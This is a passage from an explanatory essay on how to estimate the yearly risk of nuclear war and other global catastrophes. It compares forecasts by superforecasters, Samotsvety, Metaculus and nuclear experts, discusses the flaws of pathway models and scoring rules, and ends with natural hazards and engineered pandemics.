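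More facts don't necessarily settle the matter. During the crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. According to other accounts, which Baum and colleagues also cite, Arkhipov did help to calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

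It is also unclear whether a near miss should make anyone more worried. Luisa Rodriguez, in a study for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019), observes that in many false alarms, officers looked for other evidence of an attack, found none and traced the fault. This may mean that the checks work. The 1961 accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, is less reassuring. A bomber broke up in the air, and one of its two nuclear bombs went through three of its four arming steps before it hit the ground.

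A commenter on a forecast by Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record, cites the researcher Anders Sandberg's argument that many near misses without a war are weirdly reassuring. If 16 incidents had each carried a 20% chance of nuclear war, the probability of getting through all of them would have been about 3%, compared with 85% if each had carried a 1% chance. So the typical near miss probably carried a low risk of war. However, this doesn't tell us much about the worst one. If Kennedy was right about Cuba and the other 15 incidents carried a 1% risk each, the chance of no war was still 57%. Another commenter on the same forecast thought that Cuba alone had at least a 20% chance of ending in nuclear war, and the absence of a war since then doesn't rule that out.

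### A forecast for London

Rodriguez's study also averages three estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia: 0.9% from Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model, 0.24% from a survey of national security experts, and 0.01% from superforecasters. Later forecasters used the result, 0.38%, as a starting point. More than three quarters of that figure comes from the false-alarm model, which covers only accidental war and depends on a guess about how leaders would react.

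After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people wondered whether to leave large cities. In early March, eight forecasters, five of them members of Samotsvety, estimated the chance that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They thought Rodriguez's average was too high for normal times since the Cold War, because leaders had learnt from close calls and had new ways to de-escalate. For the crisis itself, they put the risk of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia at 0.067% a month, or about 0.8% a year. After three more steps, they estimated a 24 in a million chance of death, equivalent to losing about ten hours of life, and they did not recommend leaving.

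That figure leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts. The forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, and including all of them would have lowered the combined estimate to 3.1 in a million.

Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist, published a critique later that month, edited by Josh Rosenberg, who later worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. Scoblic began one step earlier, with a 5% chance that NATO and Russian troops would fight within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying these gives a 1.25% chance of a nuclear war between them per year, or 0.10% per month. After that point, the two chains have the same steps.

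| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| An informed person fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| Death, for someone still there | 78% | 78% |
| Death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

The results differ by a factor of 15, although the estimates for each step differ by no more than a factor of four. The last two steps affect the risk to a Londoner but matter little to the future of civilisation. Using only the first two steps, the yearly risk of nuclear war reaching London is 0.14% for Samotsvety and 0.81% for Scoblic.

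Scoblic objected that the "new" ways to de-escalate seemed to mean the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. Since then, most arms control treaties between the two countries had collapsed. Above all, Scoblic thought an 18% chance for London implied a confident answer to one of the oldest open questions in nuclear strategy, whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it has begun. A general who ran the American nuclear forces said in 2018 that their annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

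The forecasters replied that two corrections would remove most of the gap. They said that their readers were unusually likely to leave London early, which accounted for a factor of three, and that Rodriguez should have combined the three estimates with a geometric mean (multiplying them and taking the cube root), which gives 0.13% instead of 0.38%. Scoblic largely accepted both points. A geometric mean is less sensitive than an ordinary average to one high estimate and tends to combine forecasts better in practice, but it is very sensitive to a low one. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.03%, while the ordinary average would still have been 0.38%.

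The two sides disagreed most about whether the war would spread to London, and neither had much evidence on that. The reply doesn't address this disagreement. The two sides were never far apart on the chance of an exchange, so a lower starting point can't bring their estimates much closer together.

### Whether nuclear war has usable odds

Scoblic also questioned whether this kind of estimate makes sense. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be worked out from past cases, from uncertainty, where they can't. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so Scoblic considers such a war a nearly perfect example of uncertainty in Knight's sense. Scoblic quotes the nuclear specialist James Acton, who accepts probabilistic forecasting in general but said of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude."

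The forecasters disagreed, saying one could start with Laplace's rule or with methods that have more steps. A commenter tried a two-step version with a list of 16 close calls since 1953. Laplace's rule gave a 24% chance of a close call each year and a 5.8% chance that a close call ends in a detonation, which multiply to 1.4% a year. This calculation adds no new evidence, because close calls are informative only if somebody judges how near they were. The first figure is 17/71 and the second is about 1/17, so the number of close calls cancels out and leaves about 1/71, which is what Laplace's rule gives for the years alone.

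The two sides then argued about what probabilities complete ignorance would imply. Scoblic had said that even odds would be reasonable for a strike on London. The forecasters answered that if a nuclear exchange could end in four ways (a single accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or something worse), ignorance means 25% for each. Scoblic and Rosenberg replied that splitting containment into more outcomes, such as one battlefield, one region and one country, could make a large war look as unlikely as one liked. They were right, but even odds also depend on how the outcomes are divided.

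These objections don't justify refusing to give an estimate. The statistician Spencer Graves argues that people who refuse to speculate about the probability of nuclear war behave as if it were negligible, which is itself an unrealistic speculation. Anyone deciding whether to leave London, or how much to spend on preventing a war, has to act on some view of the odds. Scoblic also gave numbers, despite the objections. But these estimates are so uncertain that the second digit is meaningless, and often the first doesn't mean much either.

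### Professional forecasters on the same war

Metaculus asked 13 of its most accurate forecasters about the same crisis. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives their median estimates on 24 March: an 11% chance that Russia would detonate any nuclear weapon before the end of the year, including in a test, a 2% chance that one would kill somebody outside Russia, and a 0.35% chance of full-scale nuclear war. "Full-scale" meant the United States and Russia each launching at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies.

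The forecasters considered an accident or false alarm the most likely route to full-scale war. They counted two serious incidents in 50 years, a Soviet false alarm in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket, for a rate of 4% a year. If false alarms accounted for half of their 0.35% annual risk, their estimate implied that each such incident had roughly a one in twenty chance of ending in full-scale war. This is far below the one in three that a uniform prior gives for a single case, and it seems more realistic, though still a guess.

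By October 2022 the war looked more dangerous. Samotsvety gave a 16% probability to Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, and traders on prediction markets also saw a real chance of nuclear use. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which collects forecasts from that autumn, lists Samotsvety's estimate of a 1.6% chance of a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine. Together these estimates imply about a one in ten chance of escalation after first use, so most of the fear that autumn was about an attack that would probably not have devastated the rest of the world.

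### Thirty-six experts and twelve crises

The disagreement between Scoblic and the London forecasters might have been unusual. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) tested how much people disagree about the same crisis. They held three workshops in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with one each on North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 experts who took part included skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and country specialists.

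Each group received four invented crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. In one, the United States announces that it will station nuclear weapons in South Korea, and after an exchange of fire North Korea launches missiles at the air base where they will be stored. The experts estimated the chance that the crisis would climb through five further levels:

1. A hundred more people die.
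2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses one against an American state.

They could also give probabilities for skipping levels. They discussed how each step might happen but did not share their probability estimates. The third level included any detonation outside a country's own territory, even a test, so it is broader than nuclear use as defined earlier.

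For one of the China crises, experts' estimates of the chance of an attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, an all-out nuclear war would start after 11 seconds on average by one expert's numbers, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Kwong and colleagues still found very large differences after setting aside the most extreme answers, and could not tell whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with China or Russia.

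Much of this comes from compounding. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance results in an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, while giving each 1% results in 1 in 10 billion. Many people would call both views "unlikely at every stage".

The estimates had no relationship to profession or expertise, although earlier studies had found specialists more pessimistic than forecasters. The experts also disagreed about how a crisis would lead to all-out war. On average, each expert's numbers implied a 70% to 75% chance that such a war, if it happened, would follow one particular sequence of steps, but for every crisis the group named between five and eight different sequences as the most likely. In about two thirds of cases, the answers implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop at each level than to escalate to the next, so most of the experts were optimistic about controlling a nuclear war.

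Kwong and colleagues conclude that forecasting won't produce reliable estimates of how different decisions change the risk of escalation, but they still think it is useful for finding out where experts disagree. They ask forecasters to round to one significant figure, or to the nearest power of ten, and to publish their uncertainty. They attribute the spread in estimates to real disagreement about escalation rather than to the method. That seems only partly right, because by their own account some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and nobody had to estimate the shortcuts. An expert who leaves the shortcuts blank and enters small numbers for five steps can end up with a probability far lower than they would give if asked directly.

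The workshops also started with the crisis already under way. Turning their results into a yearly risk requires knowing how often such crises happen, so the problem of counting them remains.

### How the method goes wrong

A pathway model can include only the paths that somebody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues warn that their model may therefore underestimate the total risk, even though some of its inputs are probably too high. Adding paths helps, but the 2018 model's 14 scenarios are also only the ones its makers could identify.

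Another error is to treat the steps as unrelated. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one is conditional on all the steps before it, but people often estimate them separately. Suppose leaders are cautious half the time, with a 1% yearly chance of a crisis and a 2% chance that a crisis turns nuclear. The other half of the time they are reckless, and the figures are 5% and 20%. Multiplying the averages, 3% and 11%, gives 0.33% a year. The true risk is 0.51%, because most crises happen under reckless leaders, when they are also more likely to turn nuclear.

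Errors in the inputs can also be correlated. Someone who is wrong about how cautious leaders are might estimate all four inputs too low or all four too high. In the example at the start of this section, the average risk would then be eight times the central estimate, compared with 2.4 times when the errors are independent. Barrett and colleagues assumed that most of their inputs were uncorrelated, so their interval is probably too narrow.

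Finally, the whole model may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have argued that for very unlikely disasters this possibility can matter more than the calculation. The probability of a disaster is the model's estimate times the chance that the model is sound, plus the probability of the disaster if the model is unsound times the chance that it is unsound. The bottom of Hellman's range, for example, is 0.02% a year. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind it is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is 1% a year, the total is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.12% a year. Most of that comes from the chance that the reasoning is flawed. An expert who gives all-out war in a crisis a probability of one in a million billion would need to be almost that certain that they understand how such a war could start.

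## What experts and superforecasters say, and how far to trust them

A forecaster can also estimate the whole risk at once, without multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. The largest collection of such estimates comes from a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people, within a five-year period, by 2045. The experts all had at least five years' experience in nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. A sample of 401 Americans from the general public answered a shorter version.

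| Group | Median by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Annual rate at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% |

The experts differ more among themselves than their median differs from the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, at or below the typical superforecaster's answer, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Converted to yearly rates, the middle half of the experts' answers ranges from 0.05% to almost 1%, a factor of twenty.

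People who gave high estimates pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control treaties. People who gave low estimates argued that deterrence had worked since 1945, and that killing ten million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at cities.

The sample included very few people from eastern Europe or eastern Asia, although Russia, China and the two Koreas are central to the problem, and the questionnaire was only in English. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks. Experts with government ties tended to give lower estimates and those in advocacy groups higher ones, though the groups were too small to rule out chance. People who worry about nuclear war may also be more likely to make a career of studying it.

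In October 2025, Alexander Sorg presented an article at Harvard about the survey, giving the same medians, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025). The estimates date from the spring of 2024.

### Where they expect it, and what would change their minds

Williams and colleagues also found that participants, on average, attributed 26% of the risk of such a catastrophe to a confrontation between Russia and NATO, 20% to one on the Korean Peninsula, 19% to India and Pakistan, 14% to Israel and Iran, 13% to China and the United States, and the remaining 8% to everything else.

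The participants then estimated the chance of various events before 2030, and said how their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045 would change if they knew each event would happen. In the table, fighting means more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, and "× 2" means the forecast would double.

| Event before 2030 | Experts | Effect on their forecast | Superforecasters | Effect on their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
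| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | × 3 | 5.5% | × 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | × 1.4 | 6.5% | × 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | × 1.5 | 30% | × 1.2 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. If an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance and multiplies the risk by 2.3, then 58% of the total risk lies in futures where China invades Taiwan by 2030. Yet participants named China and the United States as the main cause only 13% of the time. This may be partly because an invasion would be a sign of a more dangerous world generally, and participants were asked what they would believe after learning of an invasion, not what it would cause. Also, the Taiwan multiplier is based on only 36 experts' answers, and medians from different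 questions don't have to be consistent.

The forecasts of nuclear use have a similar problem. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate detonation before 2030 and a 1.3% chance of one by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack. At that rate, the chance of either by 2045 is about 8%. A deliberate detonation would raise the median expert's forecast of a catastrophe from 5% to 20%. Taking 20% of 8% gives 1.6%, about a third of the experts' direct forecast. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 0.15%, compared with their direct forecast of 1%. Forecasters may expect the years after 2030 to be more dangerous, or the medians may again be misleading. People may also give different probabilities for the same catastrophe depending on whether they estimate it directly or in steps.

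An accidental explosion would not change the median forecast. About 15% of participants would lower their forecasts, because the shock might push governments to act.

The median expert thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would halve the risk. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differ by more than that reduction.

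### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Over four stages, participants shared their forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

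The table gives the final median forecasts. Catastrophe here means nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Only 13 of the experts were nuclear specialists.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
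| | US college graduates | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Extinction through nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| | US college graduates | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The two groups disagree more about worse events. For a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030, the medians were almost the same, at 4% for the superforecasters and 4.5% for the nuclear experts. Only four of the experts answered that question. The experts' figure was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2030, and 20 times theirs for extinction.

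The gap on extinction by 2100 is smaller but still about sevenfold. The superforecasters give a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction, which implies that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. The experts give 8% and 0.55%, which implies about 7%. The experts' extinction figure is higher because they think a catastrophe is twice as likely, and nearly four times as likely to kill everyone if it happens.

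The second factor depends heavily on nuclear winter. Some participants expected one even from a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one. Those who gave low figures also pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere, and that people live on remote islands and in the Arctic. The probabilities are so small that nobody has much practice with them. Someone who lowers an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 has cut it by 90% but hardly feels any change of opinion.

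The superforecasters expected more warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than the experts did, but less use of the weapons.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, though each had time to hear the other's best arguments. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they could not be proved wrong for a long time. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

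That evidence is about AI, and psychology may explain less of the disagreement about nuclear risk. Nobody has tested a model of nuclear winter on a real nuclear war, and nothing that happened between June and October 2022 could show which model was right. Two reasonable people who trust different models can therefore argue for four months without changing their minds. But if each thought the other equally competent, their estimates should still have moved closer together, so stubbornness probably played some part.

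The tournament teams' explanations show that many forecasters started from the record since 1945 or from the near misses, so their forecasts are only partly new evidence. Averaging a superforecaster's estimate with one from Laplace's rule counts the same peaceful decades twice. One team also wrote that different base rates could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### Older surveys

Surveys of this kind go back to the 1990s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, asked specialists in 1988 about the spread of nuclear weapons and added a question about nuclear war in 1997. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts on security and non-proliferation about a nuclear attack. In 2015 a think tank, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), polled 50 national security experts about a much larger war.

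| Who answered | Event | Period | Forecast | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997: 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapon used in combat | 10 years | 5% | 0.5% |
| | | 25 years | 11% | 0.5% |
| | | 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| | | 100 years | 40% | 0.5% |
| Tetlock, 1997: 23 others | Nuclear weapon used in combat | 10 years | 13% | 1.4% |
| | | 25 years | 18% | 0.8% |
| | | 50 years | 30% | 0.7% |
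| | | 100 years | 42% | 0.5% |
| Lugar, 2005: 79 experts | Nuclear attack | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015: 50 experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| Tournament, 2022: 13 nuclear experts | A tenth of humanity killed | to 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Tournament, 2022: 88 superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed | to 2050 | 1.83% | 0.06% |
| Survey, 2024: 110 experts | Ten million killed | to 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
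| Survey, 2024: 41 superforecasters | Ten million killed | to 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The PS21 figure is uncertain because Williams and colleagues give it both as a median of 5% over 25 years and as 6.8% by 2030. The yearly rate for the second would be more than twice that for the first.

The annual rates differ by a factor of more than 40, much of it because the estimates cover different events. But that doesn't explain the last rows. In 2022, superforecasters gave a yearly risk of 0.06% to a nuclear war that kills 800 million people. In 2024, they gave 0.05% to one that kills ten million, which ought to be considerably more likely. The two panels did not have all the same members, and in 2022 the invasion of Ukraine was recent. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice of year and panel can matter as much as an 80-fold difference in deaths.

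Participants in 1997 could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and anyone closer to zero than to 10% had to round down to zero, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). An average of 5% among 11 experts could therefore mean that about half of them said zero and the rest said 10%, whatever exact numbers they had in mind. The 1997 figures are also averages, which a few high answers can pull up, whereas the later surveys used medians.

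The yearly rate implied by the non-experts' answers falls from 1.4% over ten years to 0.5% over a hundred. The more likely reason is that they started from a number for the first ten years and didn't raise it enough for longer periods, a mistake psychologists have often found, but they may have expected the world to become safer. The experts' answers imply a more stable rate, with a temporary rise. They gave an 11% chance of nuclear use in the first 25 years, and their 50-year figure implies a 20% chance in the 25 years after that.

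### How much a quiet decade proves

The Lugar survey's 20% is the most alarming number in the table, but no nuclear attack followed in the next ten years. That is evidence against the experts' estimate, though it doesn't prove them wrong. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how much less to trust the estimate.

Suppose that someone in 2005 thought it equally likely that the right forecast for a decade was 20%, as the Lugar experts said, or 2%. If it was 20%, a decade without an attack had an 80% chance of happening. If it was 2%, the chance was 98%. After the quiet decade, the probability that the Lugar experts were right is

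0.5 × 0.80 ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 45%

Ten years without an attack thus lower confidence in the alarming forecast from 50% to 45%, and another ten lower it to 40%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 145 years in total, assuming that neither forecast changes.

The decade without a nuclear attack is very weak evidence against the Lugar figure, but there are better reasons to doubt it. Its yearly rate of 2.2% is nearly double what Laplace's rule gives for the record since 1945, and Laplace's rule itself probably overestimates the risk. The survey was also taken four years after the attacks of September 2001, so many of the experts presumably had nuclear terrorism in mind.

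### What a track record can show

Nobody can show that they are well calibrated on nuclear war. Kwong and colleagues point out that this would require many cases of nuclear use and near misses, but there have been only a handful of crises in which nuclear use was remotely plausible. Evidence of forecasters' calibration must therefore come from other questions.

For superforecasters, most of that evidence comes from geopolitical questions with deadlines one to six months away, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The 2022 tournament allows a somewhat longer test, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by the middle of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The educated members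 of the public did much worse. Their average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants, which is a good reason to give the public's 10% less weight. The median answer did much better than the typical individual's.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the test favoured people who expected little change. A high score is weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, because the no-change rule also did well and it would put the chance of nuclear war at zero.

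The results also do not show which group to believe about the distant future. Participants with the best short-run scores were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than those with the worst. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

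Both groups made their most striking mistake on AI. Across four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One question asked about AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

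Forecasters who expect advanced AI too late allow too many years for a catastrophe to come first. This mistake also raises a doubt about their low nuclear forecasts, because someone who habitually expects things to stay the same will forecast well in most years and very badly in the year of a nuclear war. This is only a hint, though, because by 2022 nuclear peace had lasted for decades, whereas AI was already changing quickly.

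### Twenty-five years later

Tetlock's old surveys provide the longest test so far. In 2022, he and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the declaration with a test explosion. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

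Experts on proliferation had an average score of 0.034, better than the other participants' 0.057. When experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The experts also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. This suggests that expert judgement about nuclear weapons can have some value even 25 years ahead.

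The specialists' advantage in forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons is encouraging, but it depends on only three countries whose status changed: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Specialists did no better than anyone else at forecasting changes to national borders. Participants who expected more countries to acquire the bomb were also not more likely to expect nuclear war, so skill at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons may not carry over to forecasting nuclear war.

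The forecasts made in 1997 about nuclear war can now be scored for their first 25 years. The proliferation experts again did better than the others, but the result means very little. They had given lower probabilities, and no war occurred. With only one outcome to score, the ranking runs from the lowest probability to the highest, and anyone who answered zero got a perfect score. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

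Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions. A forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a war occurs, the penalty is 3.0 for someone who said 5% and 4.6 for someone who said 1%. Under the Brier score, the penalties would be 0.90 and 0.98. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, but it can't help anyone choose between forecasters as long as no catastrophe happens.

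### Telling a 1% forecaster from a 5% forecaster

Suppose nuclear weapons have not killed ten million people by 2045. The typical superforecaster gave that outcome a 99% chance and the typical expert 95%. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should then favour the superforecaster by 51% to 49%. It would take about 73 such periods in a row without a catastrophe, or roughly 1,500 years, for the superforecaster to become 20 times as credible as the expert.

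A catastrophe would be more informative, because the expert gave it five times the probability that the superforecaster did. But it would still leave a 17% chance that the superforecaster's lower estimate was right.

A faster approach is to test the same people on many rare events with short deadlines. A forecaster who gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance expects one to happen, while another who gives each 5% expects five. The results would usually be enough to tell who was closer. This would show who handles small probabilities well in general, but not who understands nuclear war.

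Questions about earlier steps towards war are more relevant. The 2024 survey's questions about Taiwan, Iran and fighting between nuclear powers have a deadline at the start of 2030, and experts and superforecasters disagree widely on some of them. For example, the experts gave a 20% chance of fighting between India and Pakistan, three times the superforecasters' figure. But a forecaster can be right about how often crises happen without knowing how often they turn nuclear.

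Forecasts of that later step often can't be scored. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite, American intelligence agencies concluded in autumn 2022 that if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The Russian troops withdrew that November before anyone had encircled them, so the estimate can't be tested. It did contribute to an American diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against nuclear use.

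Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in the tournament, which is the best reason for now to give them equal weight. The simple average of their medians is a 3% chance of ten million nuclear deaths by 2045, and the geometric mean is 2.2%. That makes the yearly risk about 0.1% to 0.15%. The experts' answers vary so much that they would justify a range from 0.05% to 1%.

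## Adding pandemics, volcanoes and other catastrophes

Even without a nuclear war, some other global catastrophe could happen before anyone builds advanced AI. A global catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. Some possible causes have no record, but others have one going back thousands or millions of years, which makes their rates easier to estimate than the rate of nuclear war.

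### Asteroids, eruptions and natural pandemics

The data are best for asteroids, because astronomers can count them. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports a simulation of five million near-Earth objects, three of which hit the Earth. For real objects wider than 140 metres, this implies about one impact every 11,000 years, or a 0.2% chance in 20 years. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three hits, and a fourth would have changed it to one impact every 8,300 years. No known object has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones.

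Most impacts of that size would devastate a region without killing 800 million people. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid wider than a kilometre will hit Earth in the coming century. The chance is so low because astronomers have already worked out the paths of 95% of these asteroids. They also cite Seth Baum's warning that nobody knows how large an impact would make civilisation collapse. Baum would treat any asteroid wider than 100 metres as a possible cause of global catastrophe.

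The rate of very large eruptions is much less certain. Estimates for eruptions as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million years. Over 20 years, the chance of one is between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300,000. Newer evidence makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, as researchers once thought.

Natural pandemics are far more common. *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* (Joi, 2024) reports an estimated 23% chance of a COVID-19-scale pandemic, with more than 25 million deaths, within ten years, and a 48% chance within 25. Both figures correspond to 2.6% a year. But 25 million people are only 0.3% of humanity, and even the 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of the world's population, well short of a tenth.

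The Black Death in the fourteenth century may have killed a tenth of humanity, though over somewhat more than five years. One such pandemic in two thousand years would be a rate of 0.05% a year, or 1% over 20 years, as high as the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war. Modern medicine is a good reason for a lower estimate today, though not too much lower, because air travel spreads disease quickly. Of the natural hazards, only pandemics could add noticeably to the total over a few decades.

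### What humanity's age rules out

A list of known hazards leaves out any that nobody has thought of. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by using the age of the species. If natural causes have a constant yearly chance μ of wiping out humanity, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, the rate at which the chance would be one in ten. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

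This is the same reasoning as in the rule of three, with a one in ten chance instead of one in twenty. Even the 1 in 87,000 bound limits the risk of natural extinction to 0.02% over 20 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested how much the selection effect among survivors could distort the result. They assumed that a single chance event made humans able to study their past. However rare that event was, the 1 in 87,000 bound loosened by less than a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a short past. The bound fails only if science needs a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible.

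The larger problem is that the bound covers only extinction. Disasters that killed half of humanity every ten thousand years would be compatible with it, because the species would have survived. Baum also points out that the bound does not account for how natural hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Modern societies depend on electricity grids and international grain trade, which early humans did not have.

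### Engineered pandemics and extreme climate change

Laplace's rule is little help in estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic. For most of history nobody could have made one, and the cost and skill required are falling, so past years without one are weak evidence about the next twenty.

Several states have run large biological weapons programmes, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a weapon from anthrax. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two ways in which an engineered disease might bring down civilisation. In the "wildfire" scenario, the disease spreads so destructively that law enforcement and supplies of food, water and power break down. In the "stealth" scenario, it infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. An attacker could instead target crops.

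Mirror bacteria are a more speculative danger. They would be synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on creating them, because immune systems and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail to stop them.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered extinction caused mainly by an engineered disease extremely unlikely, but not impossible. Ord's estimate was as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century, or 0.7% over 20 years at a constant rate. Neither estimate is based on a historical record, and both concern outcomes far worse than the death of a tenth of humanity.

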